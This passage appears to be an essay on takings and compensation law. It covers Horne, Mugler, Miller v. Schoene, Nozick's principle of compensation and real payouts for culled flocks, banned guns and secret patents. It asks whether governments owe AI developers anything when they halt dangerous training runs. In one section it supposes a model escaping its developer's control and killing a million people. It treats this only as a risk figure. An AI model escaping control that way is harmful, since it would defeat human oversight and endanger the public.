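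But the Court held in Horne that goods get the same protection as land when the government physically takes them. Under a federal scheme to stabilise the market, a committee could require raisin growers to give up part of their crop free of charge. It demanded 47 per cent in the 2002–2003 season and 30 per cent in the next. The Hornes, a California family, refused and turned away the trucks that officials sent to collect the raisins. The government then fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus more than $200,000 for disobeying the order.

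A lower court had read Lucas to mean that the Constitution protects raisins less than land. Eight of the nine justices disagreed. Roberts wrote that the government has to pay when it takes your car, "just as when it takes your home". Lucas was about regulation. People may expect new rules about their possessions, but they don't expect anyone to take those possessions away. It made no difference that the growers might have received some of the proceeds after the committee sold the raisins and deducted its expenses.

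The government also said that the Hornes could have avoided the scheme by growing something else. Roberts replied that selling fruit was not a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for raisins. He distinguished an earlier case in which companies had to disclose information to get a licence to sell dangerous pesticides. An AI company that needed a licence to sell a dangerous product might resemble the pesticide makers more than the Hornes.

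Justice Sotomayor, who dissented, found the Hornes' position baffling because they admitted that the government could have banned them from selling the same raisins without automatically owing them anything. Roberts accepted that a ban might cost a grower just as much as a seizure, but he said that under the Constitution the government's means matter as well as its ends. That is not a very satisfying answer for a grower who has lost half a crop. A better defence might be that a government that seizes raisins gains something it can sell or give away, and would be tempted to take more if it never had to pay. That reason is weaker when officials destroy goods and keep nothing, as the Army did in Manila. Echeverria and Blumm, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, expected the decision to matter far beyond raisins, and mentioned patents and cigarettes.

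The Court cancelled the fine without needing to work out just compensation, because officials had already put the market value of the raisins at $483,843.53 when they fined the Hornes. Three of the justices who agreed there had been a taking would first have asked how much the scheme had raised the price of the Hornes' other raisins, because that benefit might count as part of the payment.

The Court made an exception to the use of market value in Pung v. Isabella County, decided on 23 June 2026. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that when a government seizes and sells property for unpaid taxes, compensation starts from the price at a fair public auction, even if the property might have been worth more. Inverse Condemnation's *Pung decided just compensation may not always mean fair market value* (2026), by lawyers for the family that lost, says the decision covers only tax sales and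 does not change the usual rules for eminent domain. So a company whose chips the government seized for safety could still ask for their market value.

### Should governments pay more often?

The legal scholar Richard Epstein thinks the present test makes it far too easy for governments to avoid paying. In *Takings* (1985), he argued that owning property means holding a bundle of rights, including the rights to use and sell it, and that a government that removes any of these rights has taken property. The size of the loss affects how much the government owes, but not whether it owes anything. On this view, the choice of denominator in Keystone should not have mattered, because the companies had lost the use of 27 million tons of coal, even though they owned much more.

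Epstein mainly objects that governments can shift the cost of public benefits onto owners. Suppose that a ban on mining is worth $50 million to the public but would cost the mine's owner $80 million. A legislature that had to compensate the owner would probably drop the ban, but one that did not have to might pass it. This argument is weaker when everyone agrees that a restriction is worth its cost, but even then the restriction can put too much of the cost on one owner. Rehnquist made this point in Keystone by quoting an 1893 decision, which said that the Fifth Amendment stops the public from making one person bear "more than his just share of the burdens of government".

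Defenders of regulation reply, as Holmes did, that a government could not function if it paid for every loss it caused. A new speed limit lowers the value of some delivery businesses, and new building standards lower the value of some stocks of bricks. Officials would have to find everyone affected and value every loss, and the valuations alone might cost more than many of the rules were worth. Stevens added that we all accept some restrictions on our property and gain from the restrictions on everyone else's. Nobody thinks taxpayers are owed a refund if they get back less in public services than they paid.

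Epstein's partial answer is that the payment does not have to be in cash. Suppose a town forbids ten neighbours on a hill to build any higher. Each loses $5,000 because she can't add a storey, but gains $6,000 because the others can't block her view. The town owes them nothing, because each has already received more than she lost. If the rule applied to only one of the ten, she would have a good claim to compensation, because she would lose $5,000 and gain nothing while the other nine enjoyed the view at her expense.

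This works well on a small hill, but most laws affect millions of people in different ways. A court could hardly calculate what each of them had gained and lost, and Stevens pointed out that courts have never had to. Epstein's rule would require a vast number of payments or guesses. The Penn Central factors also involve guesswork, but they let courts dismiss most small claims quickly. They work less well when a rule imposes a very large loss on a few owners for everyone's benefit. Those owners would not be hard to find, and the government could not object that it would have to pay millions of people.

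Some supporters of regulation think the Court has already moved too far towards owners. Wolf (2026), in *Cornerstones and Keystones*, argues that the Roberts Court has quietly overruled several takings precedents by ignoring or neutralising essential language in them. He wants the Court to consider openly whether it has good enough reasons to abandon a precedent, as it is supposed to do when overruling one.

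Even Epstein thinks that a state owes nothing when it stops someone from committing a nuisance, and Stevens quoted him on this in Keystone. Rehnquist also accepted the exception, but only a narrow version. He thought it should not cover a law that was partly meant to protect towns' tax revenue, or one that wiped out the whole value of a property. A company whose own AI system endangered the public could not count on Epstein or Rehnquist to support its claim for compensation.

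## Is anything owed when the restricted activity is itself the danger?

The dock in Duluth threatened nobody and was simply a safe place to tie up a ship in a storm. A tree that spreads disease is itself a danger. If the owners of a nearby orchard cut it down, they destroy someone else's property to save their own, much as the shipowner did, but that property was what was harming them. It is therefore much less obvious that they should pay.

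German lawyers distinguish defensive necessity, where someone acts against the thing causing the danger, from aggressive necessity, where someone acts against an innocent person's property. The German Civil Code has a section for each. Section 228, on defensive necessity, lets a person damage or destroy a thing to ward off a danger it poses, if this is necessary and the damage is "not out of proportion to the danger" (Federal Ministry of Justice translation). That person owes damages only if he was at fault for the danger.

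Section 904 covers property that is not itself the source of the danger. The owner must tolerate the damage but can claim compensation. Messner-Kreuzbauer (2024), in *Tracing the Permission to Act in Necessity in the Germanic Tradition*, reports broad agreement on such cases among German, Austrian and Swiss lawyers today. They accept that people may invade someone else's property if they have no other way to save a life, someone's liberty, or property worth disproportionately more, but must pay compensation even though they did nothing wrong. Swiss and Austrian courts can sometimes reduce the amount.

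The two sections differ in what they permit as well as in who pays. Suppose your neighbour's dog, worth €1,000, attacks your sheep, worth €800, and you can stop the dog only by shooting it. Under section 228 you may shoot, because the loss is not out of proportion to the danger, and you owe nothing. Now suppose a flood threatens the sheep, and you can save it only by breaking up your neighbour's €1,000 shed to make a raft. Under section 904 you may not touch the shed, because the sheep is not worth far more than the shed. If the sheep were a prize ram worth €20,000, you could break up the shed, but you would have to pay for it.

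In an Austrian case from 1937, guards who discovered a mail bomb threw it into an empty outdoor restaurant next door, saving their own lives and a valuable printing machine. The restaurant was an innocent thing because it had nothing to do with the bomb, so its owner was in the same position as Feinberg's cabin owner. If the guards had instead destroyed the bomb where it lay, they would hardly have owed the sender compensation for it.

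Keating's idea of fairness explains this difference as well as why the shipowner had to pay for the dock. The guards shifted a danger onto someone who had no part in it. When you shoot the dog, you only put the loss back on its owner. The owner may be blameless, if a thief let the dog out, for example, but section 228 does not require fault. An AI company that had taken every precaution could therefore be in the dog owner's position. Both sections belong to private law, so they don't settle what a state owes, but American judges have reasoned in much the same way about states.

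### A brewery, a brickyard and two hundred cedars

In 1877 Peter Mugler built a brewery in Salina, Kansas, for $10,000. Three years later Kansas voters amended the state constitution to ban alcohol except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. Mugler and the state agreed that the brewery was now worth at most $2,500. He kept brewing, and a court fined him.

Mugler lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). Justice Harlan wrote that everyone owns property on the implied condition that they won't use it to injure the community. A state that stops an injurious use is therefore not taking anything for the public, and the owner can still sell the property or use it for something else. Harlan contrasted this with eminent domain, in which "unoffending property is taken away from an innocent owner". It made no difference that brewing was legal when Mugler built the brewery,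 because Kansas had never promised not to change its laws.

This is close to specificationism. On Harlan's view, Mugler's property right never included harmful uses, so the ban did not infringe it. But the legislature largely decides what counts as harmful. Harlan said that judges would strike down a law with no real connection to health, morals or safety, but a legislature could meet that test quite easily. A year earlier, in *State of Kansas v. Walruff*, a federal judge named Brewer had ruled for another beer maker, holding that a state could not ban a lawful business without compensating its owner.

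Justice Field agreed with Harlan about Mugler but dissented in a companion case about another brewery. The Kansas law required officers to destroy the liquor they found in an illegal brewery, along with the bottles, glasses and other equipment. Field could not see how destroying the glasses protected anyone's health, since they had many lawful uses. He thought officials who remove a nuisance may destroy only what they have to. His objection would matter to the owner of AI chips, which can be used to forecast the weather as well as to train a dangerous model.

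J. C. Hadacheck's loss was much larger than Mugler's. In 1902 he bought eight acres of fine clay outside Los Angeles, well away from any houses, and built kilns there. As the city grew, it annexed his land and then banned brickmaking in a district of about three square miles around him. He said the land was worth about $800,000 for making bricks and no more than $60,000 for anything else. He also said nobody had complained in seven years, although neighbours swore that his smoke and dust had made people ill.

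In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Hadacheck's conviction for making bricks in a part of Los Angeles where the city had banned it. Justice McKenna accepted that brickmaking was a lawful business, but held that a city could treat it as a nuisance in a particular place. Otherwise, he thought, the first person to arrive could stop a city from growing. Hadacheck could still dig up the clay and make bricks elsewhere, though Hadacheck said this would cost too much. McKenna did not decide what would happen if a city banned the digging as well.

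Hadacheck's kilns were there before the neighbours affected by their smoke, but that gave him no protection. This seems hard on him, though he could have foreseen that a growing city might reach his kilns. A rule that protected the first arrival would also let one landowner decide what everyone around him could do with their land.

Cedar rust, which damaged Virginia's apple orchards, is a fungus that lives alternately on red cedars and apple trees. It does cedars almost no harm, but the small growths it produces on them release billions of spores, which the wind carries to apple trees, where they spoil the fruit and leaves. The rust can't pass from one apple tree to another, so growers could protect an orchard by removing nearby cedars. *The Law and Economics of Cedar-Apple Rust* (Fischel 2004) cites a 1919 report to Virginia's fruit growers that blamed the rust for 53 per cent of the apples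 lost to disease the year before.

A Virginia law of 1914 declared cedars near orchards a public nuisance and let the state entomologist order their owners to fell them. One owner, Dr Casper Miller, had about 200 cedars along the drive to his house. He and his family put their loss at $5,000 to $7,000, two or three years' income for an average American family. The state allowed them $100 for the cost of removal and let them keep the wood, but paid nothing for the trees. Miller took the case to court, although he had voted for the law in the state legislature, where it passed by 88 votes to none.

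The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the Millers in Miller v. Schoene (1928). Justice Stone said that Virginia had to choose between two kinds of property, and that letting the rust spread would have been "none the less a choice". The apples were worth far more to the public, so the state could sacrifice the cedars. Stone did not say whether the cedars were a nuisance in the ordinary sense. Holmes joined the opinion, although six years earlier he had thought Pennsylvania's ban on mining under houses went too far.

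### Were the apple trees the problem?

Stone's remark is similar to an argument that the economist Ronald Coase made famous in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Coase pointed out that stopping A from harming B also harms A, so we should ask which harm is worse, rather than just how to stop A, as people usually do. One of his examples was an English case of 1879 about a doctor who could not hear through his stethoscope over the noise from the confectioner next door. The court could stop the noise, which would harm the confectioner, or allow it, which would harm the doctor.

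Cedar rust fits Coase's argument even better, because the fungus needs both trees. Fischel calls the apple trees "co-conspirators in their own demise". Some cedar owners made the same point at the time and added that the cedars had been in Virginia long before the orchards. If both trees cause the harm, it is hard to see why the cedars were the danger and the apples were the victims, and the case for paying nothing seems to fail.

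The usual reply, which Fischel takes from the legal scholar Robert Ellickson, is that we know who is causing a nuisance because we know how people normally behave. A man who burns tyres in his garden is behaving worse than his neighbours expect of each other, and they can see this without a judge. The smoke would hurt nobody if they moved away, but they are only living in their houses, while he is doing something unusual. This shows that people can identify the source of a danger without first calculating costs, though it doesn't refute Coase, who was interested in which arrangement would cost least.

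The reply works badly for cedars, as Fischel admits, because growing a cedar is as normal as growing an apple tree. He thinks Virginians used another standard and protected whichever crop was worth more. But knowing which trees should go doesn't tell us who should bear the loss. Suppose Miller's cedars were worth $7,000 to him and would do $50,000 of damage to the orchards. If he had a right to keep them, the growers could offer him $20,000 to cut them down, and he would probably accept. If the growers had a right to be free of rust, he would have to cut them down anyway, but without payment.

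Virginians were divided on this. Fischel found that growers usually got their neighbours to agree to the felling without using the law, and did the work or paid for it. The law originally funded payments to cedar owners with a special tax on apple trees. But landowners started claiming for wild cedars that were mostly worth more as timber than standing, the fund began to run out, and the growers decided to fight the claims. Courts in West Virginia allowed compensation under a nearly identical law, but the awards were tiny.

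Fischel concludes that Virginia was right not to pay, because working out the compensation would have cost far more than the compensation itself. That is a good reason not to pay for a row of wild cedars along a fence, but the cedars on Miller's drive were different, and a single valuation would not have been expensive. Epstein thought the owners should have been paid, largely because a cedar is a passive carrier of the disease. He seems right about Miller. The cedar owners did nothing unusual and gained nothing from controlling the rust, which had never hurt their trees.

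An AI company would have trouble using Coase's argument in this way. It could say that its model would threaten nobody if there were nobody to threaten, just as the rust would spoil no apples if there were no orchards. But the people at risk contribute to the danger only by being alive, which is normal behaviour. If training a very powerful model endangers them, the training is fairly clearly the source of the danger. The dispute is about whether it endangers them at all.

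### Acts that only might do harm

Mugler's lawyer had a better argument than Harlan allowed. One of the charges was only for making beer, and nobody proved that Mugler had meant to sell it. Beer that a man brews for himself poses little danger to others. Harlan answered that the whole ban might fail if everyone could brew for himself. Virginia's entomologist could similarly condemn every cedar within two miles of an orchard, including trees with no sign of rust. Kansas and Virginia both stopped some harmless people because the states could not easily distinguish them from harmful ones.

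In chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick tried to work out what people are owed when their activities are restricted because they are dangerous. He pictured each person as surrounded by a boundary that others may not cross without consent. Punching someone crosses the boundary, while driving past him only risks crossing it. Nozick rejected two simple ways of dealing with risky acts: allowing them all and making people pay for any harm they cause, or banning them all and compensating no one.

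Nozick's main objection to relying on later payment was that it would leave people afraid. If anyone were allowed to break your arm as long as he compensated you, you would live in fear of it even if nobody ever touched you, and nobody would pay you for the fear. Nozick also thought that compulsory exchanges divide the gains unfairly. If you would sell your bicycle for $1,000 and a stranger would pay $1,500, you might agree on $1,250 and each gain $250. If he can take the bicycle and leave $1,000, he keeps the whole gain. Also, some people could not afford to pay for the harm they cause, and people who are killed cannot be compensated.

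Banning every risky act would be no better, because almost everything people do has some chance of hurting someone. Nozick wanted a principle for deciding how small a chance is acceptable, but he could not find one in the natural-rights tradition. If people may impose a risk of one in a million, it is hard to explain why they may not impose a risk of one in 900,000.

Nozick therefore looked for something in between, and considered a driver with epilepsy. The driver might have a seizure at the wheel and kill someone, so other people have good reason to stop him from driving. But he might also drive all his life without hurting anyone. Nobody can tell in advance which will happen, and Nozick asked why the driver should bear the whole burden of everyone else's ignorance. In a society that depends on cars, he can't get to work or see his friends without one. Nozick concluded that the people who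 make themselves safer by stopping him should pay for something like taxis. This is his principle of compensation, which requires those who forbid a merely risky activity to compensate people for the disadvantages the ban causes them.

Nozick considered the obvious objection that others owe the driver nothing if they have a right to stop him, and should leave him alone if they don't. He replied that they may have a right to stop him only if they pay. This is a good reply, because a permission can be conditional on payment without contradiction, as it is under the Takings Clause.

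### How much, and to whom

Nozick limited the principle in two ways, and both would matter a great deal to AI companies. The payment covers only the disadvantage the ban causes compared with a normal situation, not everything the person would have gained. If the driver has to spend $4,000 a year on taxis but saves $3,000 by not running a car, the others owe him $1,000. If he had hoped to earn a million dollars as a racing driver, they don't owe him the million, because people in a normal situation don't earn that much by racing.

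Nozick defended this by distinguishing productive exchanges from unproductive ones. If you buy bread from a baker, you are better off than if the baker had never existed, but if you pay a man not to endanger you, you are only as well off as you would have been without him. Nozick thought that people who sell this kind of safety can't demand the price they might have got by bargaining, which could be almost any amount when lives are at stake.

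Under the principle, people who are forbidden to play Russian roulette on others are also owed nothing. A man who does this to a stranger with one bullet in six chambers will usually hurt nobody, but no one thinks we must pay him to stop. Nozick's first explanation was that the principle covers only important activities that nearly everyone takes part in, such as driving. He meant this to exclude roulette and also the use of an unusually dangerous manufacturing process, so it might exclude an AI company's restricted work too.

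Other libertarians found the principle far too generous to governments. In a 1977 essay, the economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted no state at all, argued that people may use force only against actual or imminent attacks. If fear of a risk were enough, he thought, a government could forbid almost anything. He also denied that anyone could calculate the right payment, because an outsider can't know how much a loss matters to the person who suffers it. His first objection is to the ban itself, so it doesn't apply once everyone agrees the ban is justified. The second shows that any payment will be rough, but the driver would surely prefer a rough payment to nothing.

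A libertarian who accepts the ban could still complain that the payment is too small. If the would-be racing driver gives up a million dollars to make other people safer, he bears most of the cost of their safety. Nozick's distinction between exchanges explains why the driver can't charge whatever frightened people would pay, but not why he shouldn't be compensated for his full loss. A better defence might be that the principle only protects people's ability to lead an ordinary life, so it doesn't compensate them for lost ambitions.

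People who are not libertarians can object that a "normal situation" is a strange baseline. In a town where everyone cycles, the driver with epilepsy loses nothing by giving up his car, so nobody has to pay him. If everyone in the town later buys a car, they have to pay for his taxis. By the same logic, a ban on training large models would require little compensation while only five companies trained them and a lot once every company did, even if each run was equally dangerous. Companies would also benefit from making a dangerous practice normal.

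The exclusion of unusual activities has a related problem, which Nozick himself noticed. Whether an activity is unusual depends on how we describe it. Driving with epilepsy is rare, but it can also be described simply as driving, which nearly everyone does. Similarly, hardly any company trains a model on tens of thousands of chips, but this can also be described as running software, which nearly every company does. It also isn't clear why being common should matter so much. In some places people celebrate by firing guns into the air, and sometimes the bullets kill someone. A city that banned this would not owe the shooters anything, however many there were.

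Perhaps what matters is that drivers impose roughly equal risks on one another and nearly all gain from the arrangement. The driver with epilepsy adds a bit more risk than the others to an activity they all accept, while the man with the revolver imposes a large risk on someone who gets nothing in return. This test seems to fit the examples better than counting how many people do something, and it is more useful for AI.

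### The gambler or the driver?

The argument against paying AI developers rests on comparing them to the man with the revolver. Suppose a company is about to train a model that has a one in 1,000 chance of escaping the company's control and killing a million people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000, compared with about 0.17 for the man's game, even though his chance of killing someone is much higher, at one in six. None of the people at risk from the training run have agreed to it, and most of them don't own shares in the company.

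The company also could not pay for the damage. If a court valued each life at $10 million, damages would come to $10 trillion, and if the model killed everyone, nobody would be left to collect them. So the company could not reasonably ask to go ahead and pay for the harm afterward. Under section 228, a person could destroy a thing this dangerous without paying for it. Mugler lost three quarters of his brewery's value over a much smaller danger. If this description of the run is correct, asking the public to pay the company to stop is a bit like the gambler asking for his lost winnings.

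Unlike the gambler's game, which is no use to anyone, the company's model might help to cure diseases. That is a reason to set a higher bar for stopping the run, but once we have agreed that stopping it is justified, we have already weighed those benefits and found them insufficient. They could support payment only if they made the risk one that people generally accept from each other, as they accept the risks of traffic.

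The argument for paying developers starts from uncertainty about which models are dangerous. Suppose ten companies are legally training similar models. Experts think one of the models will turn out to be dangerous, but they can't say which, and some respected experts think none will. The government stops all ten runs. At least nine of the companies would have harmed nobody, and they lost their runs because the rest of us could not tell them apart from the tenth. Nozick made the same complaint on behalf of the driver. We are safer because the companies stopped, so we should compensate them for the disadvantage.

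The fact that someone would have turned out to be harmless can't be enough to earn him compensation. Imagine ten men, each with a ten-chambered revolver and one bullet, and suppose only one of the guns would have gone off. Nine of the men would have hurt nobody, but we would not pay them for putting their guns away. The driver deserves compensation because his extra risk is fairly small, he is doing what everyone else does, and he can't live normally without driving. A developer deserves compensation only if at least some of these things are true of it too.

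Expert disagreement can help a developer by lowering the estimated risk. If half of the experts put the chance of disaster at one in 1,000 and the other half at zero, someone who trusts them equally should put it at one in 2,000. The expected number of deaths in the earlier example then falls from 1,000 to 500, which is still enormous. Disagreement would matter much more if credible estimates ranged from zero to one in a billion, but the restriction would then be hard to justify.

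Even a developer that won this argument would not get much from Nozick's principle. Nearly every other company also does without enormous training runs, so a company forbidden to carry them out has hardly lost anything compared with a normal situation. It might recover the cost of moving a half-finished data centre to other work, the equivalent of the taxi fares, but not the profits it had expected from the model. A small laboratory would have a stronger claim if the restriction were so broad that it kept the laboratory from using ordinary computers, because almost everyone uses those.

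### What would settle it

The most important fact is whether the company's own activity creates the danger. A developer whose model might escape is in the dog owner's position. A company that loses a warehouse of chips because somebody else's model might use them is closer to the restaurant next door to the bomb. Many cases will fall between these. If a company rents its chips to a developer for a dangerous run, the chips help cause the danger, much as the cedars did, though the company may know as little about the model as Miller knew about spores.

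The quality of the evidence about the particular company also matters. In 1891, as a Massachusetts judge, Holmes held that an owner was entitled to compensation after officials killed a horse they wrongly believed had glanders, a disease that spreads to other horses. Fischel suggests that the owner won because he had never had a chance to show that the horse was healthy, whereas cedar owners could dispute how far their trees stood from an orchard. A developer whose model was deleted overnight and later proved to be safe would have a similar complaint, though a weaker one if the government had first let it present its own tests to an independent panel.

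Whether the developer is more like the driver or the gambler depends partly on how large its risk is compared with the risks other businesses impose, and partly on whether it could pay for the harm. A company that could buy insurance against the worst plausible accident would be able to compensate the public, which the gambler can't do, and an insurer's willingness to sell the policy would be some evidence that the danger was modest.

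Finally, the government may have helped to create the danger. If you leave your neighbour's gate open and then have to shoot his dog, you owe him for the dog under section 228, because the danger was your fault. A government that had only allowed companies to build powerful models would probably not be at fault, since Kansas owed Mugler nothing even though it had once let him brew. But if the government had ordered a company to skip safety tests to finish a model sooner, and then had to destroy the model because it was untested, the company could fairly ask for compensation.

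## What have governments paid when they banned or seized dangerous things?

Kansas did not have to pay Peter Mugler for his brewery, but it could have, because a constitution sets only the minimum a government must pay. Legislatures often pay more, even to people whose own property was the danger. These payments show which losses elected governments have been unwilling to make owners bear, though they don't prove what anyone deserves.

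### Hens and mink

Since February 2022, a strain of avian flu that kills nearly every bird it infects has been spreading through American poultry farms. When officials confirm a case, they have the whole flock killed. *United States Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Update* (Antognoli, 2026) reports a toll of 212 million birds by April 2026, with 1,005 commercial flocks affected.

The owner of an infected flock would have a weak claim to compensation under the Constitution. His birds endanger every farm nearby, as Miller's cedars endangered the orchards, and most of them are about to die anyway, as Surocco's house was about to burn. But Congress requires the Department of Agriculture to pay fair market value for animals it orders destroyed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza (HPAI) Outbreak in Poultry, 2022-Present* (2025) reports that the department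 committed $1.195 billion to these payments in the three years to February 2025, and another $353 million to killing the birds, disposing of the carcasses and eliminating the virus.

The department's animal-health agency, APHIS, says it publishes its rates in advance because predictable payments support early reporting. This reason has little to do with the owner's need. Sentient, a news site, found that just four producers had received $301 million, including $120 million for the turkey company Jennie-O.

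A farmer can lose the payment for doing too little to prevent infection, but not simply because his flock is dangerous. Since 2018 larger farms have needed a written plan for keeping disease out before they can claim, but the audits were done on paper and some farms kept getting infected. According to the Congressional Research Service, 67 commercial sites had been infected at least twice, and the agency had paid about $296 million to sites with repeat infections. Under a rule of December 2024, an inspector must check some farms, in person or by video, before the agency will pay.

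Denmark paid for much more than the mink it ordered killed in 2020. On 4 November, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced that farmers had to kill every mink in the country, about 15 million. A mutated coronavirus had passed from mink to people in North Jutland, and health officials feared that vaccines would work less well against it. But the law let the government order the killing only of infected herds and herds near them. Within days ministers admitted that they had no legal basis for the rest of the order, and the agriculture minister resigned. Parliament passed a law providing that basis in December, when most of the mink were already dead.

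In January 2021 the government and several other parties agreed to pay the industry up to 18.8 billion kroner (about $3 billion). The deal covered the animals and their pelts, buildings and machinery that had become useless, and years of lost earnings.

It's hard to know how much of this compensation was for a justified cull. The Danish constitution promises full compensation for expropriation, so the farmers would have had a good claim even if the order had been lawful. A farmer with healthy mink far from any outbreak could also argue that the government had violated his rights, not just infringed them. But Denmark also compensated farmers with infected herds, which the government had always had the power to kill.

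### Guns after two massacres

On 28 April 1996 a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in Tasmania. Within two weeks Australia's federal and state governments agreed to ban semi-automatic rifles and most semi-automatic and pump-action shotguns. Owners had about a year to hand theirs in at published prices. They surrendered roughly 640,000 guns and received a little over A$300 million. Taxpayers funded the payments through a one-year increase of 0.2 percentage points in the public health insurance levy.

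Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when the federal parliament acquires property, but it puts no such duty on the state parliaments, which passed the gun bans. There were still good reasons to pay the owners. Nearly all of them had bought their guns lawfully and had never hurt anyone with them, and the police would have had trouble finding guns that owners did not hand in.

Britain did much the same after a gunman killed sixteen children and their teacher at a primary school in Dunblane on 13 March 1996. Two Acts of 1997 banned almost all privately owned handguns in Great Britain. Owners handed in about 162,000 and received roughly £90 million for the guns, ammunition and accessories.

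The British scheme did not pay dealers for the business they lost. A Liverpool dealer complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which rejected the complaint in Ian Edgar (Liverpool) Ltd v. United Kingdom (2000). The European Convention on Human Rights protects "possessions", and the court held that future income becomes a possession only once someone has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it. The court treated the ban as a control on the use of property and thought Parliament had struck a fair balance by paying for the stock.

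Suppose a dealer had £50,000 of handguns and could have sold his whole business for £200,000 before the ban. He would receive £50,000 and lose the other £150,000. The court's distinction looks artificial to him, because a buyer would have paid for the shop's future income as well as its guns. A defender of the distinction could say that a dealer who loses his customers can sell fishing rods instead, but nobody can lawfully sell a banned pistol to the public. That is a reasonable answer if the business can change, but a poor one if its reputation and skills were all in handguns.

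### Ideas that the government keeps secret

Guns and hens have market prices. It is much harder to value an invention that its owner may not describe to anyone.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, an American defence agency can have the Patent Office impose a secrecy order on a patent application if it thinks disclosure would harm national security. The office then withholds the patent, and an inventor who wilfully reveals the invention commits a crime. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* counts 6,471 orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. Most orders cover work that the government sponsored, but the Federation of American Scientists (2016) reported that 49 orders in fiscal 2016 fell on private inventors without government support, whom officials call John Does.

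Section 183 of the patent statute gives the inventor a right to just compensation for damage the secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. The inventor applies first to the agency that asked for the order, and can sue for the difference if the agency's offer is too low.

The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined how compensation for secrecy orders had worked. Inventors had filed 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945. The department had settled three before the inventor sued and five afterwards, and denied ten. One had become the subject of a private bill in Congress, and the other ten were undecided. Inventors had therefore won a settlement in eight of the nineteen claims that were no longer pending. But the board that acts for the defence agencies had requested over 41,000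 secrecy orders, and the committee concluded that the right to compensation was "more illusory than real".

The comparison with 41,000 orders exaggerates the problem, since the government rarely had to compensate anyone for secrecy orders on its own laboratories' inventions. In the largest settlements, International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961 for past claims, plus fees for future use, and General Electric received $400,000 in 1977, plus $875,000 for a licence. Both cases concerned radar inventions that the government had kept secret from 1941 to 1945 and had also used. The payments covered that use and the infringement of later patents, so they are a poor guide to what secrecy alone was worth. The House Committee on Government Operations thought that claimants with enough money and persistence could eventually collect.

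An inventor whose idea the government keeps secret but never uses is in a worse position, because he has to prove what he would have earned but couldn't look for customers without breaking the law. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* calls this an ironclad Catch-22. Defence agencies have also argued that if the government was the only possible buyer and chose not to buy, the inventor has lost nothing.

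A long delay can be as bad for an inventor as a refusal. The inventor in *Linick v. USA* (U.S. Court of Federal Claims, 2012) applied to the Army for compensation in March 2008 and received no substantive reply until February 2011. By then his health was failing, and the court had let him record his testimony in case he died before trial. He lost his case, but Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic settled theirs with the Air Force for $63,000 in December 2015. They had also argued that the Act was unconstitutional, but a judge dismissed that claim because the Air Force had already lifted its orders. Financial Advisor describes their settlement as a rare payment to private inventors in the Act's 65 years.

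Nuclear inventors had a clearer promise of compensation and a special board to hear their claims. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended private patents on atomic weapons and on producing the material for them. Under the *Act of August 1, 1946, Public Law No. 585* (1946), any existing patent of this kind "is hereby revoked, and just compensation shall be made therefor". *Incentives & Awards*, a review of the system from about 1976, says Congress was worried that hostile powers might learn to make the bomb. In 1954 Congress narrowed the ban to inventions useful only in atomic weapons. The U.S. Code's *Inventions relating to atomic weapons, and filing of reports* (2010) still contains the narrower ban and the duty to pay.

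The best-known claim came from Enrico Fermi's group in Rome, which had discovered in the 1930s that slow neutrons are much better at producing radioactive isotopes. The group held an American patent on the process, which the nuclear industry came to depend on. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to pay a modest $300,000 for revoking part of the patent and for having used the process without permission, as Physics Today's *Patent Claim Settled* (1953) reported.

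By the mid-1970s the Patent Compensation Board had received 38 cases and decided 29, typically in a little over three years. It did not always find for the inventor. In *Cornell Joel Grossman, D.D.S. v. United States of America*, a federal court upheld its rejection of a dentist's claim. Four of the largest claims concerned inventions behind billions of dollars' worth of reactors and enriched uranium. The government settled all four for less than $1 million in total, at most about 0.1 per cent of that value. *Incentives & Awards* presents this as a success for the board's procedure, and it was certainly a good result for taxpayers.

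Still, the atomic inventors had an advantage over most John Does, because the government was using their inventions. A court can estimate a fair royalty on a process that a factory runs every day. It has much less evidence when officials keep an idea secret and unused, even if the inventor has lost just as much.

### Reactors and coal plants

In 2002 a German law limited how much more electricity each nuclear reactor could produce before closing. In 2010 a new government raised those limits, adding about twelve years to the average reactor's life. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within months Germany had cancelled the extension, closed eight reactors and set deadlines for closing the rest, the last in 2022.

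Three power companies, E.ON, RWE and Vattenfall, complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. On 6 December 2016, the court held that Germany had not expropriated the reactors, because the state had acquired nothing from the companies. It also gave the legislature wide freedom to decide how much risk from nuclear power the public should accept. The companies therefore had no claim for the extra years granted in 2010, which the court regarded as unearned and largely the result of a political decision.

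But the court found two parts of the law unfair. The closing dates left RWE and Vattenfall unable to use all the electricity promised to them in 2002. Also, some owners had invested in their reactors during the few months when the reactors were legally allowed to run longer. The court required the legislature to provide a remedy for both groups, though not necessarily full compensation.

The court rejected parliament's first attempt at compensation as inadequate in 2020. In March 2021 the government settled with four companies for about €2.43 billion. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON €42.5 million. Vattenfall also dropped a claim against Germany for several billion euros before an international investment tribunal. Part of the money was for ending that case, so the total is not a precise measure of what the constitution required.

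The Netherlands tried to avoid paying by giving companies time. To reduce carbon emissions, a law of December 2019 banned burning coal for electricity from 2030. RWE and Uniper each owned a plant on the Dutch coast that had opened only in 2015 or 2016 and could have run for decades. They asked for compensation, and the District Court of The Hague refused in November 2022. The court accepted that the ban interfered with their property, but found that they should have foreseen government action against coal emissions, that they had ten years to recover some of their investment, and that they could burn other fuels, such as wood pellets.

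An older Dutch plant shows how much those ten years mattered. The state made Vattenfall close Hemweg, in Amsterdam, at the end of 2019, about five years before the other old plants had to stop burning coal. Vattenfall had almost no time to adjust, and the state paid it €52.5 million.

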